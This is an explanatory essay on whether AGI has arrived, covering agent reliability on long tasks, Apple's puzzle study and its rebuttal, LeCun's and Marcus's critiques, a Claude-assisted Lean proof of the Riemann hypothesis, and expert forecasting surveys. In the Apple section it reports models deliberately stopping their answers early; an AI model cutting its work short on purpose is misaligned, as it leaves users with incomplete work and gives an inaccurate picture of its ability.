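| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate ($k=1$) | Agents ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
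|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 times as long | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

So agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. This is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability, but the data are too thin to show how serious it is. METR's own curve fits about equally well, yet its estimate of the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time is 20 times the new curve's.

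*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that agents get more reliable once they are well into a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry a constant 50% risk. The agent then completes 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. The hourly failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, but only because the successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easier kind.

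Running the same task twice helps distinguish the two explanations. In this example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, exactly as often as one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. The two rates match whenever the risk of failure is constant within each task, however much the tasks differ. Double successes on the one-hour task are less common than single successes on the two-hour task if the risk falls during a task, and more common if it rises.

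Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no clear sign of a falling risk for any model. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising risk. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had actually timed people. The test assumes that the runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. Even a real rise might mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need.

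*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used a more direct method, giving nine models artificial tasks with a fixed number of steps. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four steps, but only 87% of the time with eight and 13% with 16. If the risk of failure at each step were constant, the eight-step result would imply about 76% success with 16. Across long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after a mistake. Showing them less of their earlier work made the decline steeper, so the amount of text they had to read probably wasn't the cause.

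These results support LeCun's picture, but they come from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which were already old or small when Mittal published. Mittal's projections for longer tasks also deserve little weight. Mittal projects a 42% success rate for eight steps, based on an average reliability of 61% per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves,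 so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255.

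Two other findings seemed more damaging. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models started to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. And when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size.

Within days, Lawsen (2025), who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the design of the experiments in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. In River Crossing, one of the other puzzles, the player must get actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival's agent unless her own is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. Lawsen also argued that long solutions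 to the Tower of Hanoi hit output limits, and that models often stop early on purpose, as when one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger versions of that puzzle from their revised paper, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the remaining failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could use 64,000. They usually made their first mistake within about 100 moves, out of 1,023. Models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

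Part of the collapse may just be compounding error. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects itself, it solves 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and under 1% of ten-disk puzzles. That looks like a sudden breakdown, even though the error rate per move stays the same. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

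The dispute is partly about what the test was for. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether models can carry out a long procedure themselves, so they ruled out programs, which they compare to calculators in a maths exam. They also point out that models have probably seen programs for these puzzles in training, so Lawsen's result doesn't show that a model could work out a new one. Lawsen's test is more relevant to predicting what an agent can do at work, because a programmer's job doesn't involve writing out 1,023 moves by hand. Shojaee and colleagues also didn't test how many people could do that without a mistake.

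All the models in this exchange date from 2025 or earlier. The results are good evidence that those models executed long procedures unreliably, but they do little to establish a permanent limit.

### Learning from experience

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is far more optimistic than LeCun about current methods, but he also thinks they are missing some pieces. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, these include continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning.

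Continual learning means getting better at something by doing it, and keeping the improvement. A new worker in a hotel kitchen, for example, makes mistakes in her first week that she no longer makes by her third. Ordinary use of a language model doesn't change its weights, so the model starts each job with the skills it had when training ended. Engineers can train it further, but adjusting the weights for a new task tends to make the model worse at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

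The usual workaround is to have the agent keep notes, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, though notes help more with facts than with skills. Developers also release new models every few months, partly trained on what earlier ones did, so a company's products can learn from experience even though no single model does. But this is slow, and the next model is unlikely to learn how one particular hotel does things.

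A system that can't learn on the job could still meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, but it would perform poorly whenever the work changed.

### Learning from few examples

LeCun's favourite comparison is that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Companies have trained self-driving cars on vastly more driving than that, but when he gave the lecture, none could drive everywhere in all conditions. He adds that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table after being shown once.

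Language models also need enormous amounts of text, far more language than a child needs to learn to talk. LeCun estimated that a large model of the time had trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

But he also calculates that a four-year-old has taken in more data than the model, if we count what comes through the eyes. Four years contain about 16,000 waking hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second:

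$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

That is about 50 times the text used to train the model, so by this count children learn from a different kind of data, not from less of it. But bytes are a crude measure, because a child's view changes little from one moment to the next. People born blind also get none of this visual data and still learn to reason, talk and plan.

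The calculation also weakens the driving example. The teenager's 20 hours come after 17 years of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A fairer comparison would give a new task to a model that has finished its general training. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did to finish a level. This suggests that a trained model can learn some unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people, at least when they are presented as a small grid of coloured cells, but it doesn't show whether the model could learn to drive in 20 hours.

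### Models of the physical world and other designs

LeCun explains these gaps by saying that language models have no good world model, meaning an internal model that predicts the results of their actions. Most of what people and animals know isn't in words. A cat, for example, can plan a route across the furniture using knowledge that nobody has fully written down.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, disagrees that text prediction is too simple to produce understanding. In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, he compared text prediction to evolution, which also follows a simple rule and produced complex minds. His evidence is that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems they never saw in training, and seem to develop internal pathways for doing mathematics that nobody programmed. LeCun accepts that the models are useful but doubts that success with symbols will carry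 over to the physical world. Both could be right, since Olympiad problems don't test physical skills.

LeCun's alternative is to build a system around a world model. One part perceives the current situation, another predicts the results of possible actions, and a third searches for actions that reach the goal without breaking fixed safety rules. The system plans at several levels. For example, to get from his office in New York to Paris, LeCun has to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires going down to the street.

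He wants this system to learn from video, but predicting every pixel is hopeless because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the video instead. If a car is approaching a junction, the summary could include the car's position and speed and omit the leaves.

Related methods have done well at recognising images. LeCun's slides report that one of them, DINOv2, learned visual features good enough for a simple classifier to label 86.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. This shows that a system can learn a lot about images without predicting pixels, but it is little evidence that such a system can plan a trip to Paris.

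Gary Marcus favours systems with several specialised parts, because he thinks the mind works that way. He also favours hybrids, which combine neural networks with other methods. R&D World reports that his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which does one job extremely well, and that he doubts AGI is the right goal for now. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, by contrast, is betting on one general model with small adjustments for different uses.

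An agent that calls a calculator, a search engine and a proof checker is something of a hybrid, and Marcus could fairly claim that part of its success supports his view. But the language model still controls which tools the agent uses and how it uses the results, so the agent is less of a hybrid than the mind with many different parts that he envisions.

### The critics' record

LeCun and Marcus have made many claims about what language models can't do, and some are specific enough to check.

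| Date | Claim | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Marcus: greater scale won't solve the core problems | Models improved enormously, partly through new training methods, but still make things up |
| March 2024 | LeCun: language models are not good at maths | Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems |
| March 2024 | LeCun: they are not good at using tools | Agents now use tools for hours at a time |
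| March 2024 | LeCun: they "cannot be made factual" | Astra made up fewer answers than its predecessor, but didn't stop |
| Before August 2025 | Marcus: GPT-5 will be underwhelming | Many users were disappointed, though it scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks's ten abilities |
| June 2025 | Shojaee and colleagues: models that can't follow steps reliably can't be expected to write complex code | By May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code |

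LeCun's remarks on maths and tools were a reasonable description of the models of early 2024, but he wrongly treated these weaknesses as consequences of the design. For example, he pointed out that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't do more for a harder question. Reasoning models get around this by writing more tokens before they answer.

The critics' predictions about reliability have held up better than their predictions about particular skills. Marcus has said since 1998 that neural networks make errors on inputs unlike their training data. Even Hassabis, who expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, says that today's models make basic logical errors and give wrong answers with confidence. But a prediction that something will still make mistakes is safe for almost anything, including people. Critics would be more informative if they predicted how often a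 model would fail, at which task and by what date.

The optimists have also lost some support. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in a famous essay that methods that exploit more computing power eventually work best. Many people took this as an argument for ever larger language models. Sutton has since praised Marcus for being the first to argue that language models have limitations.

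LeCun's main prediction, that language models can't approach human-level intelligence, is harder to judge. He made an exception for a "major redesign", and he could say that training models to reason, giving them tools and checking their work amounts to one. But these systems still produce one token at a time, which he said would doom them.

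## What AI systems have achieved outside tests, and the claims that AGI has arrived

The people who write a benchmark usually know the answers, but AI has also been used on problems that nobody had solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem that was probably the most famous open one in mathematics. Within two days Elon Musk had declared that superintelligence was here.

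### The hypothesis and the idea of the proof

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number $s$ greater than 1 is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}$$

The product on the right has one factor for each prime number $p$, so the function carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

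If so, the primes follow a simple estimate very closely. A formula called the logarithmic integral predicts 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498, or 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to $x$ stays below $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x / 8\pi$ once $x$ passes 2,657. That limit is about 550 for primes up to a million, and about 1.1 million for the roughly 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion. Checking zeros one at a time can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many of them.

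Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to build mathematical objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These two properties conflict. For example, a non-negative whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 must be zero.

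### What the computers checked

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Most of Lean translates what the author writes into a very basic logical language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on whether the argument is plausible or interesting, or on whether a person or an AI wrote it.

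Mathematicians had long wanted a quick and reliable way to check proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of 12 referees were only 99% sure it was correct. Hales then organised a computer check, which took until 2014, whereas Alpöge's proof passed its check in a day.

A proof described as "checked in Lean" may still prove less than it seems to. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the announcement: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. For example, someone could define "Riemann hypothesis" to mean that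 1 equals 1 and then prove it without error.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour. Alpöge had taken the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof after checking an inert copy that no malicious code could affect.

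Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Those proofs rely on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and Gödel's second theorem implies that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Hardly any mathematician would reject the result for that reason. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran separate checks and found that the result's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. He put the chance of something fishy at "approximately zero", in Xataka's translation.

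Jennifer Nielsen, who describes herself as a physics graduate student, claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a flaw in the proof, and her posts spread widely among people who think AI is mostly hype. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that experts think the proof has held up.

### What acceptance still requires

The checks cover the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but not every broader conjecture that mathematicians call a Riemann hypothesis. They also don't show why the hypothesis is true, which is what many mathematicians most wanted to learn.

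Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof "doesn't answer it at all" on the question of why the result is true, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, said "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. James Maynard of Oxford was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI. He also thought the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it.

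On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and the new version also passed independent checks. Two written accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, explain the argument step by step. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had completed an independent human review when Root.cz reported on them at the start of December.

On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz posted a much shorter derivation. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) says that it leaves one necessary bound unproved, so it isn't yet a complete proof that a person can read from start to finish. The gap doesn't put the theorem in doubt, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on her version.

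The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving the Riemann hypothesis and still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, then a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains. In December the institute hadn't decided whether Alpöge could win. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians have very strong reasons to believe the theorem, but they are still working out what they can learn from it and who deserves the prize.

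### How much Alpöge guided Claude

Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis since he was a student, and he learned the tools he thought he might need. In his note, he says he chose the direction. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and he led Claude to a similar situation where they might work for the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

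He gives one example that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. The argument chains together operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain whose length grows as $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum of length $X$, or about a thousand lifts for a sum of a million terms. He also admitted that he hadn't mastered some of the mathematics in the proof. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions higher-rank automorphic forms in particular.

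This makes Claude much more than a calculator, but Alpöge's note is almost the only evidence of who did what. He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out. He also works for Claude's maker, which went public the day before he announced the proof. His account isn't always literal. He wrote that an attempt to put the proof into ordinary language ran to over 250,000 pages, a figure many reports repeated. He later said it was a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

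Claude had less help in an earlier attempt in August, when Anthropic staff simply asked it to resolve the hypothesis. It failed, but according to Anthropic it produced a new result about the zeta function's zeros as a by-product, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge's guidance may have made the difference in November, but other things had changed too. He used an internal version of Claude, and his timeline of the discovery begins with a result that OpenAI released on 6 October. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the November model the same problem and the October result, without Alpöge's guidance.

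There is also no test of whether Alpöge could have found the proof without Claude. A draft by another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, suggests that people might have been able to solve the problem on their own. He had worked on it without AI for more than a decade, and his 940-page manuscript became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready. Even if it turns out to be right, it took much longer than the work of Alpöge and Claude, whose timeline runs about six weeks from first entry to last.

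### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

In September OpenAI announced a solution to another of the Clay institute's million-dollar problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The proof passes Lean's checks, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians disagree about whether it answers the original question. Lean's kernel can't resolve that doubt, because it only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is given.

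There was also a fight over credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's models heavily. OpenAI began its own attempt on 1 September, amid rumours that Anthropic was close to a solution, and spent millions of dollars on computing. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, which received little attention because the Riemann proof came out the same day.

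On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, though Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that one manuscript proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and that Tao called the result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years.

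These results provide a kind of evidence that a benchmark can't. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found, so contamination is much less of a worry than with ARC-AGI. Also, nobody chose the problems to suit a scoring rule, since mathematicians had cared about some of them for generations.

But a benchmark reports failures as well as successes, and OpenAI didn't say how many problems its model had tried. Solving 722 out of 1,000 would make it very reliable, while solving 722 out of 100,000 would mean it fails more than 99% of the time. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published the day after the announcement, Marcus (2026) complained about this and also that OpenAI hadn't described the procedure. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean with no generality, and that one couldn't tell which from the announcement.

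A proof is valid no matter how many attempts it took, so the failure rate hardly matters for the mathematics. But it matters a great deal for predicting how the same model would handle a legal dispute or a sick patient, where nobody can run a checker and throw away the bad answers.

### Four readings of the Riemann proof

On 22 November, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. He didn't say which system he meant or offer any further evidence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, which one proof can't establish. His narrower idea of domain-specific superintelligence fits better, since Claude succeeded where generations of mathematicians had failed, though with a mathematician directing it.

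LeCun replied to Musk that we apparently have superintelligence but still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere in all conditions. He repeated his comparison with the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, and added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). This is a good objection to Musk's claim, because driving and housework are surely among the domains of interest. It would be a weaker objection to the claim that only AGI had arrived, since several definitions of AGI leave out physical skill.

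Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, was more careful about what the proof shows. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more than any other result, as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which nobody can build a bomb with yet, though the same process might soon produce material for one. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including improving AI.

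When AI solves an obscure conjecture, a sceptic can say that the company picked whichever problems turned out to be easy for machines. That objection is harder to make about the Riemann hypothesis, because it was named in advance as a leading unsolved problem. Understanding AI notes that Bostrom's 2014 book used the hypothesis in a scenario where an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. But people chose the hypothesis because it was hard and famous, and nobody had shown that a system able to prove it would be dangerous. Chess was once a famous milestone too, and Deep Blue's skill at it did not extend to other tasks.

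Marcus makes that comparison himself. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that AGI has arrived, because if it had, Claude wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. This seems too quick, since most definitions of AGI require roughly the abilities of an ordinary or skilled person, and no person had managed to prove the hypothesis. A system could match people at every kind of mental work and still need an expert's help with a problem this hard. Claude's need for guidance is stronger evidence against Musk's claim than against the claim that AGI has arrived.

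Marcus makes a better argument about the tools. Alpöge and Claude could rely on Lean to catch mistakes and on Mathlib's two million lines of mathematics, which people had spent years writing. Biology and business have nothing like either. A medical AI can't find out in a few minutes whether its theory of a disease is right. Marcus and Yudkowsky almost agree here, since both expect the methods to work best where people can check the answers. They disagree about how many fields that includes. Marcus is thinking of contracts and robots, where checking is slow or disputed, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where an engineer can often measure whether a change made training faster.

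Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks intelligence is no longer the main obstacle, even outside mathematics. According to *Mint*, he said the remaining obstacles are specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments. If he is right, AI will do well in a field once people connect it to that field's data and laboratories. *Understanding AI* takes seriously the possibility that he is wrong, and that a system able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is consistent with both views.

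### The claim that AGI already exists

Some people had said well before November that AGI was here. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in Nature that current AI systems already have general intelligence. They reasoned that language models can hold a conversation, write programs, solve mathematical problems and answer questions in most academic subjects, and that we would readily call a person with that range intelligent. Their standard is broad competence. They don't require a system to be perfect or to work the way a brain does, and they note that no person can do everything either.

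The published replies disputed that broad performance shows general intelligence. Critics who follow Chollet judge a system by how well it learns something new rather than by how many skills it has. Aguilera Briones's comparison of definitions also counts against the claim. Astra's later success at unfamiliar games weakens Chollet's objection. However, GPT-5 cannot store long-term memories, which shows that a system can have very broad abilities and still lack one that every healthy adult has.

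The comment is most persuasive against people who keep raising their standard for general intelligence. Someone who would have accepted fluent conversation and a pass in the bar exam as signs of it in 2015 should at least explain why they no longer count. Sometimes there is a good explanation. We use the bar exam for people because a person who passes can usually do many things it doesn't test, such as remember a client from one week to the next. A language model can pass without those abilities, so the exam is weaker evidence about the model than about the person.

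In September Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also suggested that AGI had arrived. As the AGI Society noted, neither named a test that would prove it, so it isn't clear which definition they used. If they used the one in OpenAI's Charter, which is about paid work, neither a games benchmark nor a mathematical proof can show that a system meets it. Both men also lead companies that gain when investors believe AGI is here, which is another reason to ask for evidence from paid work.

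### Evidence from ordinary work

Programming is a useful field for studying what AI achieves outside tests, because people use AI there more than almost anywhere and programmers leave detailed records. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan account, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. At those rates, a team that used to make 100 code changes and ten releases would now make up to 280 changes but only 13 releases in the same time.

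The gap may have several causes. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and take responsibility when it breaks. If these steps take as long as before, faster coding speeds up only part of the job. Some of the extra activity may also be worthless, so counting lines or changes can make AI look far more productive than it is. The Riemann proof is an extreme example. Sernau's group removed 99.6% of its lines five days after publication, and what remained still proved the same main theorems.

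Counts of releases and downloads can also understate AI's effect. They miss software that companies use AI to write for their own staff, and people have limited time to try new apps, however good. The study averages over many programmers using different tools, some probably out of date, so it is weak evidence of what the best system could do in an organisation built around it. The gains may take time to appear, as they did when factories adopted electric motors.

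Averages can hide very large gains on particular jobs. Buzzard had a five-year project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In April he laughed when someone asked whether AI would help. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Superinteressante that a few months later AI did the work in 11 days. Lean could check every line of the proof, but most programmers have no similar way to check whether customers will want what they have made.

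A system that met OpenAI's definition should clearly affect figures like these, because companies would give it whole jobs and finished work would rise along with activity. A 30% rise in releases is substantial for a new tool, but much smaller than we would expect if AI could outperform people at most of the work of making software. If the gap between activity and releases exists because companies are slow to reorganise, it should narrow over the next few years even without better models.

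## What surveys and forecasters say

In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. It described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it first learned. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. All the respondents saw Cybernews's definition, so their disagreement about whether AGI already exists isn't only about what the term means.

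### How many researchers say "never"

Most surveys don't count the people who think AGI is impossible. Cybernews did, and only four respondents (3.9%) said that nobody can achieve it. This is the most direct measure of opinion on whether AGI is possible, but the sample is small. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the true share among AI researchers could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

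*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey that asked a similar question. It collected answers in the summer of 2024 from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. In the survey, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed (Tech Brew, 2025). The 24% should include respondents who think AGI is impossible, but also those who think it is possible and expect governments to ban it or researchers to lose interest. The question also didn't mention a date.

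The survey result that sceptics cite most often is about whether current methods can produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About 20% were students, and 67% gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They aren't necessarily sceptical about AGI itself, because a researcher who expects a new design to produce it by 2035 would give the same answer as one who expects it never to arrive.

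It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. OpenAI released its first reasoning models while the AAAI study was under way, and respondents might have disagreed about whether these were a new method. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said present methods are enough and 26.2% said they might be. Confidence in present methods may have grown since the AAAI survey, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions.

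Researchers are more doubtful about superintelligence. Only 5.9% of the Cybernews respondents said it already exists. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers rated the argument for an intelligence explosion, defined as one that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Half of them thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. At the time, no AI system could write a usable program from a description.

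### When researchers expect it

The 2016 survey was the first of four by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The respondents are people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, this includes plumbing and surgery, so it is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI.

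AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. But they answered in December 2024, before Astra, the mathematical proofs and most of the progress in agents.

In 2016 the 50% date was 2061, or 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was only 18 years away. The later surveys gave these dates for a 50% chance:

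| Year of survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The biggest change in the date for tasks came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned the name by doing exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments about world politics. Experts give these surveys far more thought than people give most opinion polls. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words to explain their answers.

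In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would not count as AGI if it translated only as well as an average translator. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) states the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

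The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. When asked when this would happen if it does, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would therefore be wrong to say that the experts expect AGI by 2050. Combining the two answers gives

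$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

or about a 40% chance by 2050. By the same method, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an even chance is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person. The remaining 20% isn't a vote for "never" either. It includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, that a catastrophe stops the research, or that the panel can't agree on whether a system qualifies.

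### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, which VentureBeat explains as the point when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation that way. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

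In the 2023 survey, which AI Impacts reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents put the date at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a difference of 69 years. In the 2024 survey the difference was 56 years. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the difference is so large.

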